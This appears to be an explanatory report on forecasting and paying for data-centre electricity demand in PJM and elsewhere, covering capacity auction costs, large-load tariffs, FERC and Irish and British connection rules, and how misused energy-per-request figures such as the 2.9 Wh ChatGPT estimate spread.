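In December 2026, 商傳媒 reported that FERC had approved a proposal requiring utilities, including those in PJM's region, to report loads of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry. The threshold matches PJM's July proposal. The 商傳媒 report is a second-hand summary that gives no case number or decision date, so it doesn't establish whether FERC also approved the curtailment rules.

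A history of each project is more useful for forecasting than a list of customers. Howland reported that the US Department of Energy called for continuous tracking in October. This tracking would produce such a history and show which utilities' forecasts tend to be accurate.

PJM may also see requests earlier. In November it proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint review would give PJM direct information about projects it now hears about through utilities.

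### Why the hourly shape matters

Two forecasts with the same annual energy can require different power systems. In PJM's January forecast, annual consumption grows by 5.3% a year over the next decade and the summer peak by 3.6%. The added energy, about 582 TWh a year by 2036, equals an average draw of 66.4 GW, slightly more than the 65.7 GW added to the summer peak. The new demand runs day and night in every season. Data centres can't account for all the added energy, because their average draw can't exceed their own peak. Other customers must also be using more outside the summer peak.

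PJM's average load would rise from 62% of its summer peak to 74%. Demand would stay high on spring nights, when operators usually take plants out of service for repairs, and batteries would have fewer hours of low demand to recharge. In PJM's published ratings, which Stover and Patria use, a four-hour battery counts for 52% of its capacity in 2026 but only 23% in 2035. Flatter demand is probably one reason for the drop, because a battery that runs out after four hours helps little in a shortage that lasts all night.

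For this reason, PJM uses separate hourly profiles of data-centre load for weekdays and weekends in each month. Stover and Patria build more detailed profiles by area and type of work, including the hours when a site might run on its own generators.

### Sudden losses of load

Even an hourly forecast doesn't show what happens when many data centres disconnect at once. On 22 July 2026, PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in two waves. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) explains that the data centres had switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line. The lost load was about two-thirds of the data-centre demand recorded in Dominion's area at the peak a year earlier. PJM had 30 minutes to restore the balance and did so within nine. Two similar events in the same area, in 2024 and 2025, each involved about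 1,500 MW.

Planners need to know how much load could disconnect at the same time, which depends on the protection settings at each site. Two campuses with identical hourly demand can pose very different risks if one disconnects during a brief voltage dip and the other stays on.

Since the start of 2023, ERCOT has recorded 28 events in which voltage or frequency disturbances caused at least 100 MW of computing load to disconnect. In July 2026 the Texas utility commission approved "ride-through" rules, which require large computing loads to stay connected through these disturbances. A site that fails to do so gets 90 days to investigate after ERCOT asks it to, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out, but ERCOT can disconnect it sooner if the risk is imminent. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that the commission has no authority to impose these duties on retail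 customers. Commission staff replied that the legislature had delegated sufficient authority to the commission. The Texas Blockchain Council objected to the cost of adding batteries at each site, which it put at more than $1.6 million per megawatt.

PJM filed its own proposal with FERC on 16 November. NERC is working on national standards, and 商傳媒 reports that NERC has submitted some to FERC for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at more than 100 kilovolts. Utility Dive reported in August that NERC would not set minimum ride-through requirements until 2027 and would produce a plan for further standards by March. David Souder, PJM's executive director of system operations, said the requirements need to be in place before the load connects, but at the present pace, many data centres will connect first.

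### Whether forecasters use energy per request

PJM's method for utilities' submissions works from contracted megawatts and uses no figures for the energy an AI request consumes. A utility can estimate how much of the contracted power a site will draw without knowing what the computers will be doing.

The outside forecast comes closer. To estimate demand for inference, Stover and Patria multiply the share of people who use AI by how much they use it and by the computing each use requires. They convert the result into chips and the chips into power:

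power = chips needed × 700 W per chip × 1.84 for the rest of the server × PUE of 1.1

This calculation implies an energy figure per request, although it doesn't use a published one such as Google's 0.24 Wh. It starts from a chip that performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and is idle 10% of the time. With overheads included, each operation takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 0.04 Wh. Published estimates for a short answer in 2025 were around 0.3 Wh, about seven times as much.

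This is probably because chips rarely run at top speed when answering requests, and the listed assumptions allow for idle time but not for slow running. Unless another part of the model corrects for this, it will underestimate the power needed for a given amount of use. Other assumptions could have the opposite effect. In the model, chip speed grows by 34% a year and power per chip by 10%, so energy per operation falls by only 18% a year, much more slowly than Google's energy per prompt has fallen.

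Measured energy per request could therefore help forecasters test a model of this kind, even if they never use it as an input.

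## How do forecasts become connections, power plants and bills?

A load forecast costs money once someone buys power plants or builds lines to match it. In PJM's region this happens mainly through an annual auction for generating capacity, and also through transmission plans and some utilities' own building programmes. All three commit customers' money before anyone knows how much power the data centres will draw.

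### How a capacity auction works

A capacity auction pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn for the electricity they generate. Customers who agree to cut their use during shortages can also sell capacity. PJM normally holds the auction more than three years ahead, but the latest one took place about 23 months before the year it covers, June 2028 to May 2029. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the figures for each step:

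1. PJM multiplies its forecast of peak demand by a factor that allows for reserves: 165,954 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW. The factor is below 1 because PJM counts only the part of each plant's rating that it expects to be able to rely on.
2. It subtracts 10,864 MW that some utilities secure for themselves outside the auction.
3. Owners offer their capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first.
4. Every accepted megawatt gets the same price, which PJM capped at $325 per megawatt-day.

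PJM bought 138,318 MW at the cap:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion

Utilities and other retail suppliers pay this bill and pass it on to their customers. Some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price, so customers pay less than $16.4 billion.

Even at the cap, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its target. It expects to run with thinner reserves and more risk, which doesn't necessarily mean blackouts.

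### What data centres add to the cost

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much less each auction would have cost without data centres. The table combines PJM's prices with estimates from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), Monitoring Analytics (2025) and Utility Dive. The 2025/26 cost is the monitor's total for the first two auctions minus its figure for the second.

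| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Data-centre load in the forecast | Part above existing load | Cost due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW | $6.5 billion |
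| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW | $6.3 billion |

Over the four auctions, data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total cost. Their share fell while their load nearly tripled, probably because of the price cap. Once the price reaches the cap, more data centres can't raise it further, but other changes can still raise what the auction would have cost without data centres, which reduces the share attributed to them.

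The percentages in news reports are easy to misread because they are calculated differently. The monitor's 82% for 2026/27 is the increase over the cost without data centres, while its 38% for 2028/29 is a share of the total cost. Measured as an increase, the 2028/29 figure would be about 62%.

Most of this money comes from other customers, because a higher price applies to every megawatt. Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW and the price is $100 per megawatt-day, for a total of $3.65 billion a year. New data centres add 5,000 MW, and PJM has to accept offers up to $200. The total rises to $7.67 billion. The data centres pay $0.37 billion of that, and everyone else pays twice as much as before for the same capacity.

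The monitor linked about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027/28 to data centres that did not yet exist when PJM held the auction. That estimate may be somewhat too high. In the monitor's figures, only about 4,050 MW of data-centre load in that auction counts as existing, but utilities in just four areas had recorded 8,167 MW at the July 2025 peak, so some of the load "above existing" was probably already running.

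Capacity costs are only part of a bill. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. The monitor attributes $11.11 of that to data centres' effect on capacity costs. For the year through July, Utility Dive gives $10.48, or 9% of the price. Neither figure includes any effect of data centres on energy prices or transmission. The wholesale cost had risen by $38.34 in a year. Energy accounted for $23.47 of that increase, and January was especially expensive. The monitor's evidence falls well short of showing that data centres caused the entire increase.

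The effect on an individual customer can still be large. Utility Dive quotes an energy executive's estimate that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028. That matches the elevenfold rise in the auction price.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put more of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that the model's errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own version of the model. Both explanations can be true, because a flawed model can make growth in demand more expensive than necessary. Adding the $12 billion to the monitor's $29.4 billion could therefore count the same money twice.

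### When a lower forecast doesn't lower the price

Each 1,000 MW in the forecast requires 940 MW of capacity, which costs about $112 million a year at the latest auction price. But lowering the forecast by 1,000 MW would probably not have saved this money, because PJM was short of capacity and would still have bought nearly everything on offer at $325. PJM estimated that meeting its full target would have cost another $0.8 billion, which is the cost of the missing 6,831 MW at the same price. The forecast would therefore have had to fall by at least 7,300 MW before the price dropped.

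The December 2025 auction had the same problem. PJM used its January 2025 forecast and fell 6,517 MW short. A month later it published the lower forecast described in the previous section. If the cut for 2027 was between those for 2026 and 2028, using the new forecast would have removed a third to two-thirds of the shortfall, but the price would have stayed at the cap.

The monitor estimated that without the cap, the December 2025 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, which implies a price above $500. The cap protects customers from an inflated forecast, but PJM notes that it can also reduce investment in new supply. The latest auction attracted only 525 MW of new and upgraded generation.

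High prices for a single year may not persuade anyone to build a plant that takes decades to pay off. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) cites a May report in which PJM calls the present market incompatible with securing enough capacity, partly because its price commitments last only one year.

PJM therefore plans an extra purchase of new capacity, the "reliability backstop". Under PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the target is the auction's shortfall minus any new supply that others can show they have arranged. Lower forecasts from utilities could shrink the purchase from about 6,800 MW to 630 MW (see the previous section). Charles River Associates describes a political agreement in January 2026 that called for 15-year contracts, which would make an error here harder to correct than one in the annual auction. Even at the auction's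 price of $325 per MW-day, the difference of 6,170 MW would cost about $730 million a year, or $11 billion over 15 years.

FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). PJM proposes to start on 1 March 2027 and to recalculate the shortfall first (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). It wants the large loads that cause the shortage to pay, but it has no authority to send data centres a retail bill. The American Public Power Association explains that PJM can charge the companies that supply data centres, and the states decide how those companies divide the cost among customers.

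For the next regular auction, due in December 2026, PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) uses a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, 5,963 MW more than in the last auction. If the reserve factor stayed the same and no supply were added, the shortfall would grow to about 12,400 MW. PJM's next forecast, with stricter checks on data centres, is due the following January. Howland reports that the monitor and the consumer advocates who want the auction delayed warn of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

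P3 (2026), a group of power-plant owners, points to later "incremental" auctions as a safeguard, because PJM can use them to release capacity it no longer needs if large loads don't appear. But customers recover only what the market pays at that time. If PJM bought 1,000 MW at $325 per MW-day and released it at $100, customers would still lose $82 million over a year. PJM also has no surplus to release while it is short of capacity.

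### Utility plans and transmission charges

In states such as Virginia, utilities own power plants and recover the cost through regulated rates. The utility presents a long-term plan based on its load forecast, and the state commission decides whether to approve new plants. Once a plant's cost is included in rates, customers pay it back over several decades, plus a return for the utility's investors.

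Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a 1,000 MW gas plant to supply planned data centres, recovers the cost over 30 years and earns 8% a year on the unrecovered part. In the first year, customers pay $67 million towards the cost and $160 million in returns, a total of $227 million before fuel. If the data centres never open and the bill is split among a million households, each would pay $227 that year for a plant they may not need. The utility earns its return even if the plant rarely runs, which gives it a reason to accept a high forecast. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists this profit model among the obstacles to weeding out speculative projects.

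Transmission costs often reach customers in a similar way. A grid operator's planners add the forecast load to a model of the network, find the lines that would overload and plan new lines. Transmission owners build them and typically recover the cost from all customers in the area, according to their share of peak demand.

Suppose a new line costs customers $60 million a year, and a 500 MW data centre is the only reason for it. Other customers' demand peaks at 10,000 MW. If the cost is split by share of peak demand, the data centre pays 4.8%, or $2.9 million, and the others pay $57.1 million. If it never opens, they pay the full $60 million. A developer often pays for the short line to its own site, but that payment doesn't cover reinforcements deeper in the network.

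Transmission made up 17.4% of PJM's wholesale power cost in the first half of 2026, about the same share as capacity. Capacity had cost less than transmission from 2019 until it overtook transmission in June 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). Transmission charges change more slowly than capacity charges, so lines planned on today's forecasts will mostly affect bills in later years.

### Forecasts that are too high or too low

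The examples above show what customers pay when a forecast is too high. A forecast that is too low leads to a shortage, which raises prices for everyone and in the worst case forces the grid operator to cut customers off. In its report on the 2027/28 shortfall, PJM blames both a surge in demand from data centres and delays in global supply chains.

The two errors can cost customers similar amounts. In the example above, an unneeded 1,000 MW plant costs $227 million in its first year. If PJM had 1,000 MW too little and the capacity price rose by just $5 per megawatt-day, its customers would pay $252 million more. The price rise could end after a year or two if new plants opened, but customers would pay for the unneeded plant for 30 years. But a plant isn't wasted if demand arrives three years late, so a planner needs to know how likely the load is to arrive at all, as well as whether it will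 arrive on time.

### How new load can lower rates

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for others. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, so its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of sales.

| What happens | Fixed costs | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $2.0 billion | 20 TWh | 10.0 cents |
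| It needs $100 million a year of new equipment | $2.1 billion | 22 TWh | 9.5 cents |
| It needs $300 million a year | $2.3 billion | 22 TWh | 10.5 cents |
| The utility spends $100 million a year, but the data centre never opens | $2.1 billion | 20 TWh | 10.5 cents |

Other customers gain if the data centre pays more than it adds to costs. In this example the break-even point is $200 million a year, which the utility can reach more easily if its network has spare capacity. Other customers are therefore most likely to gain where a region has more plants and lines than it needs. They are less likely to gain in PJM today, because extra demand in a tight capacity market also raises the price of capacity for existing customers. A utility could truthfully report that a data centre lowered its network charges even though the regional auction raised its customers' total bills.

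### Tariffs for large loads

Many utilities now have special tariffs that make large customers bear more of the risk that their forecasts are wrong. These tariffs typically require a deposit, a minimum monthly charge and a fee for leaving early. AEP Ohio's tariff, which the state's regulator approved in 2025, requires new data centres above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period.

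Suppose a developer contracts for 200 MW at $10 per kilowatt per month, or $24 million a year. The tariff has an 85% minimum and an exit fee of three years of minimum charges. The utility needs the full $24 million a year to pay for the equipment it has built.

| What the data centre does | Payment without a minimum | Payment with the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Draws 200 MW | $24.0 million a year | $24.0 million a year |
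| Draws 80 MW | $9.6 million a year | $20.4 million a year |
| Leaves early | Nothing after it leaves | An exit fee of $61.2 million |

If the data centre draws only 80 MW, the minimum charge cuts the amount left for other customers to pay from $14.4 million to $3.6 million a year. The exit fee covers about two and a half years of the full cost, after which the utility needs a new customer for the equipment.

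The deposit matters because a developer may use a separate company with few assets for each project. If that company went bankrupt, a $40 million deposit would leave $21.2 million of the exit fee unpaid.

Such a tariff also improves the forecast. A developer that needs 200 MW but contracts for 400 MW has to pay for at least 340 MW, which comes to $16.8 million a year more than if it had contracted for 200 MW. After AEP Ohio introduced its tariff, the requests on its list fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some developers that withdrew may have taken real projects to places with easier terms, so the drop doesn't measure how many requests were speculative.

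These tariffs have limits. A 12-year contract covers less than half the life of a 30-year plant. The minimum charge recovers only the utility's own costs, so it does not help customers elsewhere in the region who pay a higher capacity price.

### FERC's orders to the grid operators

FERC is trying to write similar protections into the rules of the transmission grid. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to set clear terms for co-location, in which a data centre connects directly to a power plant. One of the new services, "contract demand", lets the customer reserve grid capacity for only part of its load. For example, a 500 MW data centre next to a 400 MW plant could reserve 100 MW, and planners could then build for only that amount. If the plant broke down, the data centre would have to cut its use to 100 MW.

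Agreeing on the details took longer. Energy Central, quoting E&E News, reports that in April 2026 FERC told PJM to rework its framework. On 18 June FERC also ruled on requests to reconsider the December order, according to Blank Rome's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

The same day, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional operators under its authority: PJM, MISO, SPP, CAISO, NYISO and ISO-NE. Their regions carry nearly two-thirds of US electricity load. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, explain that each operator had 60 days to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. The orders define a large load as a new customer with a peak of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts. They cover five areas of reform:

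| Area | What FERC wants |
|---|---|
| Applications and studies | Studies within 60 to 90 days, proof of readiness, and financial commitments that grow as the project advances |
| Cost shifting | Public data on the cost of grid upgrades, and standard agreements with minimum payments |
| Co-location | Clear rates and terms for loads that share a connection with a power plant |
| Flexible service | Cheaper or earlier access for customers that can reduce their use |
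| New generation | Joint studies of a large load and a new plant nearby |

The minimum payments address the risk that lines will sit idle. If a data centre never opens or uses less power than planned, its supplier still owes part of the upgrade cost. The operators also had to report within 30 days whether they would have enough generation for the new loads.

The operators started from different positions. Wilson and Li describe SPP, in the central United States, as the furthest along because it already had a process for large loads. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, had seen the fastest growth in data-centre capacity but had not set dates for new rules. New York's operator planned to file changes by December 2026 and rules on co-location in 2027. In California, the transmission owners run the application process for new loads instead of the operator. In November, PJM and other operators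 filed reforms, including PJM's plan for a single review of loads and plants.

White & Case notes that FERC left a wider rulemaking open for regions without such operators. Wilson and Li think separate orders are also easier to defend in court than one national rule. But the orders can differ, so a developer could face a higher deposit in one region than in the next.

FERC has also turned down some proposals to protect existing customers. PJM wanted to curtail new large loads that didn't bring matching generation. In October, FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). According to RTO Insider, FERC also denied the market monitor's complaint, which sought to establish that PJM can reject large loads, and said it was considering the issues in other cases.

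The monitor would prefer to take data centres out of the regular capacity auction. They would instead buy capacity in a separate auction where only new plants could make offers, according to Utility Dive. Households would then not pay a higher capacity price because of a data centre that is later cancelled. This would be difficult because plants take longer to build than data centres.

### The cost rules in the new federal law

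The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which also contains the reporting clause described earlier, would require utilities to charge data centres more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce other customers' charges (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026, *Grid Funding from Data Centers*). In the line example above, if the data centre had to pay half of the $60 million a year, other customers would pay $30 million instead of $57.1 million.

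The Act gives FERC 90 days to act on the cost rules. That period ends on 3 March 2027 if counted from the president's signature on 3 December. The Act also has a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", which lists further protections that states could adopt. As with the backstop purchase, states matter because a utility's lower transmission charge reaches households only if retail rates reflect it.

Goggin and colleagues, at the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimate that the changes would collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Only the additional $35 billion is a gain for other customers. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work, which the consultancy published before the Senate passed the final text.

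Any estimate of this kind depends on a forecast of data-centre load. For example, if the Act raised transmission charges by $10 per megawatt-hour, collecting an extra $35 billion would require 3,500 TWh of sales, such as 350 TWh a year for ten years. If only half that load appeared, the extra revenue would halve. Utilities might offset part of the loss by spending less on new transmission lines, but only if they had not already built them.

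In *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the US Department of Energy urges PJM to go further by making large new users pay for the generation they need as well as the infrastructure.

### Connection rules in Ireland and Britain

Ireland requires data centre developers to supply capacity as well as money. Its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, decided in December 2025 that new large data centres must provide generation or storage on site or nearby to match the grid capacity they request. This equipment must take part in the electricity market so that it can help the system during a shortage. After a transition period, new renewable generation in Ireland must also cover at least 80% of a data centre's annual demand.

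The 100 MW campus from the first section uses about 736 GWh a year, so it would need about 589 GWh of new renewable electricity. Wind farms that average 30% of their maximum output would need a capacity of about 224 MW to supply that. The campus would also need enough controllable generation or storage to match its connection capacity. A developer who asked for twice the capacity it needed would have to pay for twice as much of that equipment, which should discourage inflated requests more than a deposit would.

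Britain has focused on its queue for grid connections. Requests for demand connections grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, far above the country's peak demand. In February 2026 the regulator, Ofgem, asked for views on how to remove speculative projects, such as by requiring larger financial commitments and stronger evidence that a project is viable. The government also wanted to prioritise projects it considers strategic, such as those in its AI Growth Zones.

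| | Ireland, December 2025 decision | Britain, February 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| What an applicant proves | That it can meet the generation and renewable requirements | That the project is ready, for example through rights to the land, with stricter tests under discussion |
| What it supplies | Matching generation or storage, and new renewable electricity | Financial commitments, but no matching power plant |
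| What it reports | Renewable energy use and emissions, every year | Progress towards building the project |

Under the Irish rules, a data centre that uses all the power it requested does less harm because it brings its own capacity. The rules also raise the cost of building there, and gas-fired generators on site could increase emissions. The British approach is cheaper for developers and should produce a more realistic queue, but a project that passes every test still adds its full load to the grid. Britain would then have to secure power plants for it through capacity auctions, which customers pay for through their bills.

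## What has gone wrong when unstandardised figures were used?

Some published estimates of computing's electricity use have been too high and others too low, sometimes by nearly a factor of ten. Often the original calculation stated its assumptions, and the error arose when other people applied the result to a different year or kind of request. The best-documented case is the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 2.9 Wh, ten times as much as a web search.

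### Where 2.9 Wh came from

In February 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated from outside what it cost OpenAI to run ChatGPT. It reckoned that the service needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, and answered 195 million requests a day. That October the data scientist Alex de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, used the estimate to work out the energy per request:

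- 3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 MWh a day
- 564 MWh ÷ 195 million requests = 2.9 Wh per request

The 6.5 kW figure is a server's maximum power, so the calculation assumes that every server ran at full power all the time. De Vries therefore wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh. The calculation also leaves out cooling, which would raise the figure. Epoch AI points to a larger problem in the SemiAnalysis estimate, which assumed that each answer had 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Answers in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged under 300 tokens.

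The "ten times" has a separate origin in a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". De Vries multiplied a search figure of 0.3 Wh by ten and got about 3 Wh, close to the result from the server count. But Hennessy was talking about cost, which includes the price of the chips as well as energy. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) add in *Misinformation by Omission* that he had no connection to OpenAI or to Microsoft, which ran ChatGPT's computers.

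The search figure was 14 years old by then. Google (2009) published it in a blog post to rebut a claim that one search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. The post put the average search at 0.0003 kWh, including the energy used to build the search index. Google had an interest in a low number. It has also since added its own language models to its search engine.

It's harder to tell whether 2.9 Wh was wrong for early 2023, because Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh describes a newer model on newer chips. Elsworth and colleagues' results imply about 8 Wh for a median Gemini prompt in May 2024, so a few watt-hours for a chatbot in 2023 isn't absurd. By 2025, when the press used it most, the 2.9 Wh figure was clearly too high for a short answer.

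### How the figure reached official reports

The IEA used the comparison without the "at most" in its January 2024 report *Electricity 2024*, which Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces at length. The IEA multiplied 2.9 Wh by nine billion searches a day and concluded that search engines would need "almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year". But that figure is the total. Subtracting the 0.3 Wh that each search already used leaves about 8.5 TWh of additional electricity.

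EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) followed in May. Its key messages included de Vries's figure of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request. It also extended the claim to "AI queries" in general, stating that they need ten times the electricity of a Google search.

Journalists then cited the institutions. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) credited the comparison to the IEA. A month later, Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, credited it to EPRI and repeated the 10 TWh. All four publications trace back to the same estimate, but a reader who saw the number in each could easily count them as four sources.

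Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025. Fifty-three gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, and only five called for caution or more transparency. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the IEA now quotes the companies' own figures of 0.24 and 0.34 Wh instead.

An older claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars in their lifetimes, spread in the same way. In a 2019 study, Emma Strubell and colleagues calculated 284 tonnes for an unusually compute-intensive automated search for a better model design, and 12 kilograms for one ordinary training run. After one of them posted a table with the larger number on social media, reporters applied it to AI training in general. That number was far too high for most models at the time. It is now far too low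 for the largest ones, as Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times as much.

### What nine billion requests would use

The result of the IEA's search calculation changes by a factor of 12 depending on which energy figure is used. The table repeats the calculation with Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt and with the reference values from Bahi for reasoning answers and coding agents. The last column compares each result with the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025.

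| Nine billion a day of | Energy each | Energy per year | Average draw | Share of data-centre use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT requests, 2023 estimate | 2.9 Wh | 9.5 TWh | 1.1 GW | 2% |
| Median Gemini prompts, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.8 TWh | 0.09 GW | 0.2% |
| Reasoning answers | 4.7 Wh | 15 TWh | 1.8 GW | 3% |
| Coding-agent tasks | 150 Wh | 493 TWh | 56 GW | 102% |

Planners can't use either of the first two rows to work out how much electricity AI will need. The nine billion figure is an estimate of Google searches, and nobody has published how many requests all AI services handle. The rows also leave out training, images and video. The last row isn't a forecast either, since nobody expects every search to become a programming job, but it shows that the kind of work affects electricity use far more than the disputed differences between estimates for short answers.

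In 2026 the IEA redid its own calculation and found that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' consumption. It added that video, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query.

### The internet in 1999

Claims that computers would overwhelm the grid are older than AI. On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. In the text reprinted in Mills and Lovins's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), they estimated that the internet used about a pound of coal for every two megabytes of data.

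The article summarised a longer paper. According to RMI, the energy research group that published the exchange, the paper claimed that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and would use 50% in 2008. An association of coal-burning utilities funded the paper's sponsor, the Greening Earth Society. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* found no documentation for the jump to 50%, and noted that another version of the prediction gave 30% to 50% in two decades.

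Jonathan Koomey and four others at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reviewed Mills's assumptions for the Environmental Protection Agency. Their memo of 9 December 1999, *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, replaced those assumptions with measured data where possible. Some of Mills's inputs were more than ten times too high, and the corrected total was roughly 1% of US electricity instead of 8%.

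The claim continued to circulate after the correction. According to a later paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Mills defended his analysis before a House subcommittee on 2 February 2000, less than two months after the memo, at a hearing titled "Kyoto and the Internet". Koomey eventually collected the documents in a blog post, *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*. In 2023, 15 years after the internet was supposed to use 50% of the country's electricity, all US data centres together used 4.4%. Mills also counted equipment outside data centres, such as PCs, but that can't explain a gap of this size.

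### Flat years, then growth

The next decade seemed to prove the sceptics right. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the world's data centres used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, while their computing output rose by about 550%. The energy used per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84%, or 20% a year. EPRI attributes a similar plateau in the United States to more efficient equipment and the replacement of small, wasteful company server rooms by large cloud facilities.

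An analyst who assumed in 2010 that energy use would rise in proportion to computing would have predicted about 1,260 TWh for 2018. The estimate for that year was 205 TWh. In an article from UC Santa Barbara, Masanet and Koomey list this among the common pitfalls. They say models that underestimate efficiency gains overestimate growth, and that internet traffic is a poor proxy for energy use.

Electricity use then grew faster. If the slow growth of 2010 to 2018 had continued, it would have reached about 216 TWh in 2025, less than half of the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh. The two estimates come from different models, but that explains little of such a large gap. EPRI reports that the electricity use of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, so the acceleration began before ChatGPT was released.

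Forecasters were slow to raise their estimates of electricity demand. The IEA's *Entering the Age of Electricity* raised the agency's year-old forecast of total US demand in 2026 by about 100 TWh, partly because of data centres. EPRI's 2024 report gives four scenarios for US data centres in 2030, from 196 to 404 TWh. Smith and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory estimate that US data centres already used 192 TWh in 2024, and their range for 2030 starts at 521 TWh.

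Part of that difference comes from the starting point, since EPRI began with 152 TWh for 2023 and the laboratory now estimates about 168 TWh. But even from the higher figure, EPRI's fastest growth rate, 15% a year, would reach only 447 TWh by 2030. The same document therefore probably overstated the energy of one request and understated that of the whole industry, though the industry projection can't be checked until 2030.

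Changes in definition can hide growth too. The IEA's estimate of 460 TWh for 2022 included about 110 TWh for cryptocurrencies, while its estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 covered data centres alone. Comparing the two totals gives an apparent 10% fall, but without cryptocurrencies, use rose from about 350 TWh to 415 TWh.

### Five recurring mistakes

Some reports treat a data centre's capacity as its consumption. A data centre with a 100 MW connection would use 876 GWh a year at full power, but 438 GWh at half power, which Smith and colleagues assume is the US average. EPRI equates 100 MW of capacity with the load of 80,000 homes, as does the Congressional Research Service in its 2026 report to Congress. That works out to 1.25 kW per home, about what an average US household draws over a year, so the comparison matches a data centre's maximum draw with a home's average. At half power, the data centre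 would use as much energy as 40,000 homes.

In a clearer case, the IEA's *Electricity 2024* reported an estimate of maximum energy use as average use. De Vries had calculated that the 100,000 AI servers Nvidia was expected to ship in 2023 could use "up to" 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year at full capacity, and warned that real use would probably be lower. The IEA wrote that the servers "consume an average of 7.3 TWh", the midpoint of his range. At 60% of full power, they would use 4.4 TWh a year, excluding cooling.

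One error is to treat the electricity use of all data centres as AI's. Live Science's *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?* supports its answer with the 4.4% of US electricity that data centres used in 2023. EPRI estimates that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that use, which would put AI's share of US electricity between 0.4% and 0.9%. ARI's 2026 policy paper, which argues for mandatory reporting because of AI, also opens with the laboratory's data centre totals. It avoids the error only through a footnote, which explains that the totals cover every kind of data centre, down to those of small businesses.

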